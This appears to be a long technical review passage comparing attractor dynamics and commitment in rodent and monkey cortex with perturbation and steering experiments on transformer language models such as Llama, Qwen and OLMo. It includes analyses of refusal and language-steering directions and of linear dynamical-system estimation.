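Xiao-Jing Wang showed how neurons could produce such attractors in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (2002). The model is a simulated network of 2,000 spiking neurons, with one group that favours each option. Neurons within a group excite one another, and both groups excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, so each group indirectly suppresses the other. Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), reduced the network to two variables, one per group. For group A the equations are

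dS_A/dt = −S_A/τ + (1 − S_A) γ H(I_A)

I_A = J_self S_A − J_cross S_B + I_0 + I_stim,A

S_A is the share of group A's slow synaptic channels that are open, and it decays with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The function H turns the input current I_A into a firing rate, and γ sets how strongly firing reopens the channels. J_self is how strongly group A excites itself, J_cross is how strongly group B suppresses it, I_0 is background input, and I_stim,A is the evidence for A. Group B has the same equations with A and B swapped.

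When the stimulus starts, both groups are weakly active and the state lies near a saddle point. It moves slowly there, so evidence that arrives over several hundred milliseconds can push it either way. As one group pulls ahead, it excites itself and suppresses the other more strongly, and the state moves faster towards one of two attractors. The winning group can stay active after the stimulus has gone, so the same circuit can integrate the evidence and store the choice.

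*Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making* (Piet, Erlich and colleagues, 2019) describes two-attractor networks that can integrate evidence, sort it into categories or hold a decision in memory, depending on their configuration. This makes two attractors in a brain area harder to interpret, because the area may only store a choice that another area has made.

### Pushing the state in mouse cortex

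Most of the direct tests come from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that mice use to prepare licks. A mouse receives an instruction, waits through a delay, then licks left or right for a reward. Many ALM neurons keep firing during the delay, and their activity guides the coming lick.

Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*, recorded from these neurons and briefly disturbed them with light during the delay. Without a disturbance, the population's activity moved towards one of two endpoints, one for each direction of licking. After a disturbance, it usually still went to the same endpoint. When it went to the other one, the mouse tended to lick to the wrong side. These errors link the endpoints to the mouse's choice, whereas recovery alone could also occur in activity that has no influence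 on the choice.

Recordings without a push could not have settled the question, because several mechanisms could produce the ramp in ALM activity during the delay. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review, lists some of them, including a state that shifts along a continuous attractor and one that decays to a discrete attractor. The review interprets the quick recoveries and sudden switches as favouring a discrete attractor driven by outside input. According to *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, ALM's fast recovery after researchers silence it with light suggests that other areas send it a signal that already encodes the choice. The attractors could then belong to a larger network rather than to ALM alone, and ALM could return to its endpoint because input from those areas drives it back.

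Finkelstein, Fontolan and colleagues (2021) used the circuit's normal input to push its state. In *Attractor dynamics gate cortical information flow during decision-making*, they trained mice to lick to one side if they detected a light-driven stimulation of their sensory cortex and to the other side otherwise. On some trials, further stimulation during the delay conflicted with the original instruction. Janelia's *Resisting distractions during decision-making takes commitment from the prefrontal cortex* (2021) explains that the earlier these distractions came, the more likely they were to change the choice. Late distractions still reached the motor cortex without weakening and changed its firing, but the choice-related activity there became less and less sensitive to distractions during the delay.

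The experiment comes close to testing commitment in the strict sense, because contrary evidence kept arriving but stopped affecting the choice. According to Janelia, distractions were also less effective when the motor cortex already showed a strong and consistent pattern for the planned lick. A network model that mimicked the recorded neurons accounted for the effects of both timing and this pattern with a barrier between the two choices that rises over the delay, to a height that differs between trials. In a talk on the work, Finkelstein described attractor dynamics as controlling the degree of commitment to an action.

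A later experiment shows that two circuits can look alike until someone disturbs them. In *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, Li, Chia and colleagues (2026) touched the whiskers on one side of a mouse's face for one second and had the mouse lick to that side after a four-second delay. On about 30% of trials, they distracted the mouse with a 0.2-second touch on both sides of the snout 1, 2 or 3 seconds into the delay. In the seven healthy mice, ALM neurons kept most of their preference for one side after the distraction, while neurons in several other areas did not. In 11 mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease, ALM neurons lost much of this preference, and the mice made more errors than the healthy ones. On trials without a distraction, the two groups differed little in performance or in their neurons' preferences during the delay.

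Input from other areas may also affect how deep the basins are. *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* trained artificial networks to imitate 807 ALM neurons from six mice and connected them to 128 units that represented another brain area. It then counted how often a half-second disturbance switched the decision. The results supported the hypothesis that input from the posterior parietal cortex makes the basins in ALM more robust.

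How neurons respond to new input also depends on the task. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* studied rats in an environment where the correct side kept changing, so ignoring new input would have been a mistake. Neurons in the frontal orienting fields, an area comparable to ALM, responded quickly to new input and updated the provisional choice.

### Points, lines and slow decay

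Two point attractors are only one way to hold information. A line attractor is a continuous row of resting points, which can store a graded quantity such as a total of evidence. A standard example is the oculomotor integrator, which keeps the eyes where they are pointing, but *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) shows that many different line-attractor models could describe it. A leaky integrator has only one resting point, its baseline, but it may approach that so slowly that it seems to hold a value. These three systems respond differently to a push.

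| System | Push towards the other choice | Push in an unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two point attractors | Returns fully, or ends at the other endpoint | Returns to the same endpoint |
| Line attractor | Stays where it lands | Returns to the nearest point on the line |
| Slow leaky integrator | Fades slowly, along with the choice signal | Fades at a rate that depends on the direction |

In ALM, a push along the choice direction either disappeared or sent the state all the way across, as in the top row. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports the pattern in the middle row. Researchers briefly silenced part of the hypothalamus in female mice, which moved the population state off a line inferred from undisturbed activity. When the silencing ended, the state returned to the nearest point on the line, from several positions. Such tests are still scarce.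 Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* that direct evidence in mammals had been hard to get because researchers have to target particular neurons within the ensemble.

Slow decay is easy to mistake for a resting point when there are few steps. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers kept 98% of a signal, 52% would remain after the last one.

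Researchers can also look for attractors without pushing the state, by checking whether trajectories that start apart converge. Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues (2011), in *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making*, found such convergence in rats searching a maze for food, with a separate cluster of states for each phase of the task. This is weaker evidence than recovery from a push, because trajectories also converge when they receive the same input. Balaguer-Ballester and colleagues also warn that projecting onto too few dimensions can be misleading. Two trajectories that never meet in the full space may cross in a two-dimensional plot, which then doesn't show what determines the direction of flow at the crossing.

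### A different map at every layer

The definition of an attractor assumes that the same rule applies at every step, but the layers of a standard transformer apply different rules. An experiment on a standard transformer can therefore show at most contraction over a limited number of layers. Looped models are an exception, and researchers have looked for fixed points in them, as discussed below.

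To measure it, researchers run the model twice on the same prompt and add a push to the state at one layer of the second run. They then follow the difference between the runs:

d(l) = h′(l) − h(l)

where h(l) is the undisturbed state and h′(l) the disturbed one. If the length of d falls from layer to layer, the layers contract differences in the direction tested. For example, if each of 12 layers removes 10% of the difference, 28% of the push remains. The undisturbed state keeps moving in the meantime, so the disturbed state returns to a path and not to a resting point.

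A system that chooses between two answers should bring together the states that lead to the same answer and keep apart those that lead to different ones. Contraction alone is not enough, because if the layers shrank every difference between states, the model would end up giving the same answer to all prompts.

A flipped answer doesn't prove that a model has attractors either. Suppose the margin between two answers is +2 and later layers carry it forward unchanged. A push of −3 changes it to −1, and the model gives the other answer even though it has no attractors. If there were attractors at +2 and −2, later layers would move the margin from −1 to −2, its usual value when the model chooses the other answer. Inagaki and colleagues saw this in mice, where the switched trials ended at the usual endpoint for the other direction.

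### When growth looks like recovery

The residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, and this can make a push seem to disappear. Take a state with three entries, (10, 0, 0), and a push of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is

10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.894

If later layers add 90 to the first entry in both runs, the cosine similarity rises to 0.999 even though nothing has pulled the disturbed state back. The table compares this case with two others.

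| Situation | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Cosine | Ratio of lengths | Projection on the push direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the push | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 5, 0) | 0.894 | 1.118 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth only | (100, 0, 0) | (100, 5, 0) | 0.999 | 1.001 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth, and the push changes direction | (100, 0, 0) | (100, 0, 5) | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0 | 5 |
| Correction without growth | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 0) | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1 | 1 |

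Growth alone brings both the cosine and the ratio of lengths closer to 1 than the real correction does. Growth doesn't affect the projection, which measures how much of the difference still lies along the original push. But the projection falls to zero if a later layer moves the push into another direction, as layers do when they recode information. Of the four measures, only the distance shows that the push is still at full length.

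Dilution by growth can affect the model's answer. A transformer normalises the state before each attention step, each MLP and the output, so the effect on each of them depends on the push's size relative to the state. In the example, this relative size falls from a half to a twentieth. A model might therefore keep its answer after a disturbance even if no layer corrects the disturbance. But this growth dilutes pushes in all directions equally, so it can't by itself create separate basins for two answers.

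### Displacing and disturbing Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts tested for attractors in Llama 3.1 8B by moving its state to new positions. They computed the two directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 depth-wise trajectories, and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane that these directions span. Then they ran the model on one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", replaced its state at a chosen layer with a point from the grid, and followed the trajectory through the next 12 half-layers.

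When Fernando and Guitchounts displaced states at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states came back closest to the undisturbed path. After displacement at layer 0, trajectories varied widely and often ended far from that path, and displacement at layer 31 had an even larger effect. They describe attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, but in these results recovery was best in the middle layers. The poor recovery at layer 31 is little evidence for or against attractors, because it is the last layer (counting from 0) and almost nothing remains that could correct the state.

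Their distances in the plane are absolute, so growth alone would not shrink them, but a displacement could leave the plane and persist in the other 4,094 dimensions, a danger of two-dimensional projections that Balaguer-Ballester and colleagues described. The replacement is also much more drastic than a push, because it rebuilds all 4,096 entries from two coordinates and an average, which erases nearly everything specific to the prompt. If the other token positions kept their original states, attention could restore some of that information, and the return would come from this input rather than from an attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts note that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. With a single prompt and no rival answers, the experiment shows at most that middle layers move very unusual states back towards a common path.

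Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used smaller pushes in the instruction-tuned version of the same model to test whether it could report a disturbance of its own states. They added a vector for a concept, such as "origami" or "betrayal", to the states at the tokens of one sentence. They then compared the disturbed and undisturbed runs by cosine similarity, ratio of lengths and projection on the injected direction. The cosine returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed exponentially. They concluded that the network actively weakens disturbances.

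Growth and a change of direction can together imitate real correction on these three measures, as the third row of the table shows. Hahami and colleagues did not report the total distance, so their results are compatible with real correction but don't establish it.

Other results in the same paper show that the model retained information about the disturbance. After an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences, the researchers checked where each attention head's weight from the last token increased the most. At layer 3, the largest increase was on the disturbed sentence for all 32 heads in every trial. Across layers 20 to 31, this was still true 37% of the time, against 20% by chance. The logit lens at the last token identified the sentence with 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. So the push's effect on the model's answer grew even as the push faded along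 its original direction. The model could not have told the sentences apart if its state had returned to its undisturbed path at every token position.

When asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, the model was right up to 88% of the time for injections at layer 2, but no better than chance for those at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that fits better is that too few layers remain after a late injection to turn the disturbance into an answer. The other is that the model recovers from a late disturbance before it can influence the answer, but an injection at layer 20 leaves fewer layers for recovery than one at layer 2. The growth of the state vector across layers may also contribute, because they tested the same range of injection strengths at every layer, and a push of a given length is smaller relative to a longer vector.

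Their control for a simpler task is useful for any experiment that tries to flip a choice. When they asked the model whether it had detected an injection, strong injections at layer 0 raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits. The same injections raised it by 3.22 logits when the answer was obviously no, such as when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the increase alone is not evidence of detection. A push can therefore change an answer by making one word more likely in general, without affecting how the model weighs the options.

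### Probes of constant length

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, removed much of the problem with growth by keeping the length of the state fixed. They moved a state x along a circle centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a direction at right angles to it. At θ = 0° the probe is the original state, and at 90° it points entirely along u. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed, which is the distance the output moves for a small change in the angle. Since all the points start at the same length and pass through the same layers, the general growth of the stream cannot make one angle look more stable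 than another.

Some experiments also removed the context, leaving only a token that marks the beginning of the text. Attention then could not use other words to restore a disturbed state, so any correction had to come mainly from the layers themselves.

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether real states were special by comparing them with three kinds of synthetic state. The crudest had random directions and realistic lengths. "Shuffled" states took each entry from a different real state, which preserved the average and spread of every entry but not the relationships between entries. "Gaussian" states also preserved the correlations between pairs of entries.

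The norms of real states usually grew moderately from layer to layer, while those of shuffled and Gaussian states often shrank. At the best layers, a threshold on norm growth separated real states from Gaussian ones almost perfectly. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.965 and 0.997, depending on the model. As synthetic states passed through further layers, their growth became more like that of real states. This is good evidence that the layers move unusual states towards regions the model normally uses. It doesn't show that a disturbed state returns to where it would have been, because it could move to a different normal state.

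The speed measurements come closer to a test for separate basins. Speed was low around real states and peaked about 90° away from them, but synthetic states had similar profiles when the probe covered a single layer. Real and synthetic states differed when the circle passed through two states and the probe covered several layers. A ridge of high speed usually separated two real states, whereas two synthetic states tended to share one valley. The height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones in all three models, with areas under the curve between 0.938 and 0.996.

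Finlayson and colleagues call these valleys attracting basins, but they are not basins of attraction in the sense used above. A valley is a region where the output is less sensitive than elsewhere on the circle. For a state of length 10, a turn of 1° moves the input by 0.17. If the output then moves by 0.3 in the valley and by 0.9 on the ridge, neighbouring states end up farther apart than they started, even in the valley. To show contraction, researchers would have to compare the distances between states before and after the layers. Even contraction over four layers would not show what the remaining layers do.

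### Valleys that belong to different responses

Most of this evidence concerns correction around any natural state. That may help explain why models keep producing coherent text after a disturbance, but it doesn't show when they choose. A layer could correct disturbances to the states for "Springfield" and "Chicago" equally well, long before the model had chosen either. To provide evidence about decisions, experiments have to identify valleys that correspond to different responses and show that moving the state from one to another changes what the model does.

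Refusal is the best candidate for an attractor. Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average state of Llama 3 8B Instruct after harmless requests from its average state after harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing. They mapped the model's sensitivity along this direction at each token of its responses, and many of the maps had two valleys. The model's states lay in one valley when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the other when it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?"

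Next they asked the harmless question again and moved the state at the first token of the response into the refusal valley. The model refused, and its later states mostly stayed on the refusal side without another push. By contrast, researchers usually steer a model towards refusal with a weaker push at every token.

This looks like the switched trials in mice, but the persistence may have a different cause. Once the model has written the first word of a refusal, the natural continuation is more refusal, so the text itself could keep the choice from changing without any attractor in the layers. Also, the maps illustrate individual responses, so they don't show how reliably the ridge's position predicts whether the model will refuse.

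Finlayson and colleagues averaged the layer 16 states of Llama 3.1 8B separately over English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. Maps along these directions showed one valley per language, and the English valley was the largest. States in the English valley generally led to English tokens, and states in the Chinese valley to Chinese ones.

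If steering works by carrying a state from one valley to another, a push that stops short or goes too far should fail. They therefore chose the strength of the push separately for each token, so that the state landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring valley. The table gives the percentage of most probable next tokens that were in Chinese or in another language after a push from English. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest. Each test used 10,000 tokens.

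| Strength of the push | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other language, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Lowest point of the valley | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, chosen in hindsight | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

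Aiming for the valley produced a larger share of Chinese tokens than any fixed strength, by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on other text. The differences are statistically significant, and the method did not need to be tuned for the target language. So the geometry predicts something about the model's output. But the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the valleys, because the method also adjusts the strength for each token. A fairer comparison would be with a method that does this too but ignores speed, for example by moving every state to the same distance from the Chinese average.

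Language and refusal are also broad properties of a response, and a model's state may determine that the response will be in English before it determines the content. A closer match to the mouse experiments would use a question with two plausible answers and push the state by graded amounts from one towards the other, with random pushes of the same length as a control. If the layers had a basin for each answer, small pushes would barely change the final margin, and slightly larger ones would send it to its usual value for the rival answer. If the margin instead changed in proportion to the push, the answer would still flip when the margin crossed zero, but only because the output step must select one answer. Experiments on factual recall, discussed below, come closer to this test.

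## Separating outside input from internally generated change

In the rats that counted clicks, the clicks drove the population state at first, and the population's own dynamics took over around the neurally inferred time of commitment (nTc). Commitment can therefore mean a shift from input-driven to autonomous dynamics, because evidence that no longer moves the state cannot change the choice. Autonomous motion alone does not show commitment, since the state of an undecided population also changes on its own between clicks. The population's response to a click must change too, and recordings often contain too little information to measure that response.

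### When input looks like memory

In the linear model x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), the shift would appear as a smaller B, because input moves the state less, and usually as an A closer to 1, because the state holds its value better. But A and B are difficult to estimate separately.

Suppose a neural population's activity is a single variable that follows x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), so that A is 0.5 and B is 1. Without input, the activity would halve at every step. But another brain area sends the population an input, u(t), that fades by only 10% per step.

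| Step | x | Carried over (0.5x) | Input u | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.729 |

Since x falls by 10% per step, a researcher who records only x will estimate A at 0.9. A population with that A would keep 35% of a signal after ten steps, whereas this one would keep 0.1%. The slow decay of x comes from memory in the other area. *BRAID* (2025), which describes a method for modelling neural activity with measured inputs, warns against mistaking the dynamics of an input for those of the recorded population.

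Measuring the input would not help in this example because the input is always 0.4 times x. A = 0.9 with B = 0, A = 0.5 with B = 1, and A = 0.1 with B = 2 all predict the same numbers, so we cannot tell from the data which is correct. This is called an identifiability problem. An input that varies independently of the state would solve it. If an experimenter removed the input for one step when x was 0.81, x would drop to 0.405 if A were 0.5, but to 0.729 if A were 0.9. The random clicks in the rat task, with gaps between them, provide this kind of variation.

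### Two mechanisms that fit the same recordings

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, faced this problem in real data. Two monkeys watched coloured moving dots for 750 milliseconds, and a cue told them whether to report the colour or the motion. There are two simple ways their prefrontal cortex might have ignored the irrelevant feature. It might have received the same colour and motion evidence under both cues and accumulated only the relevant kind, or the cue might have changed the evidence before it arrived.

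Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted a linear model for each possibility, one in which the cue changed only the matrix A and one in which it changed only the inputs. They inferred the inputs from the recordings in both cases, and the two models fitted about equally well. A model in which neither A nor the inputs could change did much worse, so the cue must have altered A, the inputs or both, but the fits could not show which. In the monkey that they analysed in most detail, fairly small changes in the inputs were enough to account for the cue's effect. Motion input was 38% weaker when motion was irrelevant, colour input was 22% weaker when colour was irrelevant, and the directions of the inputs changed modestly.

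They also tried both models on an artificial network built so that its inputs did not depend on the cue. Again both fitted equally well, although only one matched how the network worked. The wrong model needed suspicious fine-tuning, such as a very large number of hidden variables, but neither model needed that to fit the monkey data.

Briefly disturbing the neural population could separate the two explanations. The model in which A changes predicts that the disturbance will often grow before it fades, while the model in which the inputs change predicts that it will fade from the start. Nobody had tried this in these monkeys. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports the same inability to distinguish changed recurrent dynamics from changed inputs, so the problem occurs in more than one dataset.

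### Using the differences between repeated trials

*Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) presents a way to estimate A without knowing the input. The method uses residuals, which are the deviations of single trials from the average path for the same stimulus.

If the population in the table starts another trial at 1.2 and receives the same input of 0.4, it moves to 1.0, while the original trial moves from 1.0 to 0.9. The input adds the same amount to both trials, so it cancels out of the difference between them. That difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives the correct A of 0.5.

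In monkey prefrontal cortex, Galgali and colleagues found that the recurrent dynamics changed over the course of a decision task but were consistently stable, so deviations faded. They inferred that the pronounced rotation of the population state during eye movements came from input from other areas. According to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, a full description of residual dynamics would also predict the effects of small perturbations.

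The cancellation works only if both trials receive the same input. If the other area also fluctuates from trial to trial and its fluctuations last, the residuals will fade slowly and A will again look too large. The method also requires simultaneous recordings, which Soldado-Magraner and colleagues lacked for most of their neurons, so they could not use it. They also note that residuals alone do not reveal the input.

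A transformer has no trial-to-trial noise and therefore no residuals. The difference d(l) between a disturbed and an undisturbed run can replace them if attention brings the same information into both runs. Attention may bring in different information, however, because what it retrieves depends on the state that was disturbed.

### The rats' recordings before and after the nTc

Electrodes record only a few of a circuit's neurons, which makes it even harder to separate A from B. A click may reach unrecorded neurons first and affect the recorded ones a step or two later. An ordinary regression then mixes some of the circuit's internal dynamics into its estimate of B.

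Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, reduced this bias with subspace identification, which estimates the hidden state from a stretch of past activity and input, then fits A and B to that estimate. InputDSA, short for input-aware dynamical similarity analysis, compares the fitted matrices of two systems after rotating one system's axes to match the other's. Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks, using only two of each network's 20 variables. They built four kinds of network by combining two versions of A with two versions of B, and checked whether the method grouped networks that had the same matrix. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, ordinary regression scored 0.68 for A and 0.19 for B, and subspace identification scored 0.94 and 0.83.

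They then compared activity before and after the nTc in the recordings of Luo and colleagues, using the left and right click counts as input. After the nTc, the population's own dynamics decayed more slowly and clicks affected it less. Huang and colleagues combined the two into a measure of how far input can drive the state. For one variable, it is

B² (1 + A² + A⁴ + …)

The later terms measure the effect an input still has on subsequent steps. If A rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while B fell from 1 to 0.3, the sum over many steps would drop from 1.33 to 0.47, even though each input's effect would last longer. In the rats, the median change was a 48% drop. This fits the proposed shift well, since slower decay alone would have raised the sum.

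The analysis cannot show how abrupt the shift was, because Huang and colleagues smoothed the spikes with a kernel with a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds, which blurs any change at the nTc. The result also depends on the estimator, since ordinary regression on the same data did not show it. They attribute regression's failure to the unrecorded neurons, as their simulations would suggest.

Two of the method's stated limits matter for transformers. It assumes that input adds to the state, and it may be unable to separate input from internally generated change when the input is a linear function of the state. Both limits are a problem for analyzing attention, because the state affects what attention brings in.

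### Cortex and language models on one scale

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, by independent researcher Nathan M. Thornhill, applies subspace identification and a related measure to both brains and language models. In the abstract of a talk on the work, *Brain, or AI model?*, Thornhill warns that the obvious method for such comparisons "manufactures a confound that looks like a finding".

The comparison rests on two shares of the variation in the next state:

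input share = R²(input)

autonomous share = R²(state and input) − R²(input)

R² is the fraction of the variation in the next state that a regression on the variables in brackets explains. If input alone explains 10% and state and input together explain 83%, the input share is 0.10 and the autonomous share is 0.73. Thornhill calls a system input-dominated if the input share is larger and autonomous-dominated otherwise. The measure is biased toward input because it counts variation that either state or input could explain as part of the input share.

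For the models, the states came from the last 12 token positions of short statements, all at the same depth in the network, so "time" runs across tokens, not across layers. The input was the token vectors before the first layer, summarized as eight numbers per position.

| System | Input share | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex, waiting for rewards | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex, mental navigation | 0.002 | 0.24 |
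| Rat frontal cortex and striatum, counting clicks | under 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Five language models | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

The analysis labels all three brain datasets autonomous-dominated and all five models input-dominated, but the models' autonomous shares are about as large as those in two of the three brain datasets. The labels differ because the chosen inputs predict far more of the models' activity. The models' inputs come from the text itself, while the brains' inputs were two task variables, which leave out everything that other brain areas send. This unmeasured input cannot add to the input share and may inflate the autonomous share, as in the example with A = 0.9.

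Thornhill tested how the input share depends on how many numbers describe the input. In the two models suitable for the check, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, the share fell from 0.56 and 0.58 with eight numbers to 0.19 and 0.20 with two, and both models were then classified as autonomous-dominated. Expanding the input for rat orbitofrontal cortex from two numbers to eight raised its share only from 0.09 to 0.14 and did not change its classification. The two models therefore still have a larger input share than the rat cortex when both inputs have eight numbers. However, eight functions of the time and value of a reward offer carry much less information than eight summaries of a text, so Thornhill does not present the difference as categorical.

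A comparison within each system avoids some of these problems. In rat orbitofrontal cortex, the autonomous share was slightly higher, by a median of 0.009, when the rat had to infer that the reward conditions had changed. Only one of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar rise for statements that required inference. In the other four, the input share rose instead, which can by itself lower the autonomous share.

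### A small rise in persistence after the nTc

To study commitment, Thornhill examined the largest eigenvalue of A, the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern of activity shrinks at each step. Across 115 sessions of the click task, it was about 0.90 before the nTc and reached about 0.93 by 250 milliseconds after it. The median rise within a session was 0.016. With steps of 25 milliseconds, a rise from 0.90 to 0.916 would mean that a signal takes about 285 milliseconds to fade to 37% of its initial size, rather than about 237. This conversion is only illustrative, because the estimator gave unreliable absolute values in tests on similarly compressed data.

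The rise appeared in 75 of the 115 sessions. Taking each rat's median, it appeared in 9 of 12 rats, but a statistical model that allowed for differences between rats could not rule out a rise of zero. When Thornhill aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead, the rise was only 0.002. This suggests a link to commitment in particular, but the difference between the two alignments depended on the choice of time windows. Luo and colleagues had already estimated the time of commitment (nTc) from the same neurons, so the rise is not an independent discovery of that moment.

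The input share peaked about 75 milliseconds after the nTc and was still higher afterwards than before (0.074 against 0.055), whereas under the proposed shift it should have fallen. This may be because Thornhill's definition of the input included the running difference between left and right clicks. That difference usually matches the choice, so it can help predict the population's state even after new clicks have stopped affecting it. Huang and colleagues instead used the clicks in each time bin, and found that the clicks' influence fell.

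Thornhill found no comparable rise across the tokens that the five language models generated, but the test was too weak to rule one out. Each model completed short statements, and Thornhill compared the eigenvalue before and after the answer's first token. None of the 54 tests in two rounds was significant, but the confidence intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, at least 30 times the size of the effect in the rats' cortex. The estimator is also unreliable when a system's output becomes its next input, as it does in text generation. The tasks differ as well, since a rat has to hold its choice until it can move, while a model that has just written its answer does not.

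### Chains that pass for loops

The same analysis works poorly across layers. A chain of three stages can pass a signal along, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), after which the signal is gone. Each state predicts the next perfectly, so the chain has a large autonomous share even though no activity returns to an earlier stage. Thornhill found that simulated chains and recurrent networks had similar autonomous shares.

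All the eigenvalues of such a chain are zero, which would distinguish it from a loop, but small errors in the estimated matrix can move them far from zero. In a chain of K stages, an error of size ε can move them by about ε^(1/K). An error of 0.001 can therefore produce an eigenvalue of 0.1 with three stages and 0.5 with ten. In the simulations, the estimate for a chain was about 0.5, which looks like moderate persistence. A transformer's layers also form a chain, so *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* bases no claim on eigenvalues fitted across them. The brain results are ambiguous for the same reason, because the method cannot distinguish persistence produced by loops of neurons in cortex from persistence produced by chains.

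Thornhill trained 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks on the same simulated-click task to test whether architecture makes a difference. Each group had three architectures, with six networks per architecture, and one of the feedforward architectures was a small transformer. All the networks reached nearly the same accuracy. A network's commitment time was the first moment when it gave one choice a probability above 90%, provided it kept favouring that choice for the rest of the trial.

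The eigenvalue rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones (p = 0.013). The difference was clearer when the task added a delay without clicks before the response (p = 0.00013), and both results held in a second set of networks. With the delay, the median change ranged from +0.008 to +0.116 across the three recurrent architectures and from −0.017 to +0.003 across the feedforward ones. Without the delay, the eigenvalue rose more in a feedforward convolutional network (+0.044) than in two of the three recurrent architectures. The difference without the delay also disappeared when Thornhill used an ideal observer's commitment time instead of each network's own.

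These networks provide better evidence about architecture than the comparison between cortex and language models, because they shared a task and Thornhill knew which of them had loops. But six small architectures are weak support for a general rule. Because the measure sometimes rises more in a feedforward network than in recurrent ones, it cannot show when a transformer commits to a decision.

### Blocking attention to the evidence

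Researchers can test the effect of input on a transformer directly instead of inferring it from a fitted matrix. Information from other token positions reaches the last position only through attention, and a mask can cut it off at any layer while leaving the rest of the model intact. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) used such masks to block attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onward, to find the layer at which the model could translate without further access to them.

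A test of commitment could work the same way. Researchers would record the model's normal answer, then run the prompt again with the last position unable to attend to the evidence from layer l to the end, and repeat this for every l. The evidence cutoff would be

c = min { l : a(k) = a for every k ≥ l }

where a is the normal answer and a(k) is the answer when the block starts at layer k. Suppose the 12-layer model that settled on C at layer 8 gives another answer if the block starts at layer 6 or earlier, and C if it starts at layer 7 or later. Its cutoff is 7. The last position has then read all the evidence it needs by layer 6, two layers before the logit lens shows a stable preference for C.

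This is the counterpart of showing that clicks after the nTc don't affect the rat's choice, but it has a weakness that the rat experiment lacks. Evidence can lose its effect at layer 20 because no attention head above layer 19 reads it, whether or not the model has decided. In rats, the nTc varied widely between trials, so a click at a given time could affect the choice if the animal was still undecided but not if it had already committed. If the cutoff fell at the same layer for every question, it would probably show only where the heads that read the evidence are. It would look more like commitment if it came earlier when the evidence was stronger.

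Information can also bypass the block through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, points out that tokens between the question and the answer copy the question's content in the early layers. The answer position can get that content from those tokens even if it cannot attend to the question at any layer. Blocking only the direct route can therefore make the cutoff appear earlier than it is.

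Some experiments block part of this route by hiding the evidence from all later positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) deleted what a model had stored for attention at the positions of trigger tokens, which make it change language. As the deletion extended backward from the last layer, the trigger's effect weakened gradually until layer 17. By that layer, the model had read the trigger into its residual stream. A gradual loss suggests that reading tapers off over several layers. If so, the exact cutoff depends on how close the two answers are.

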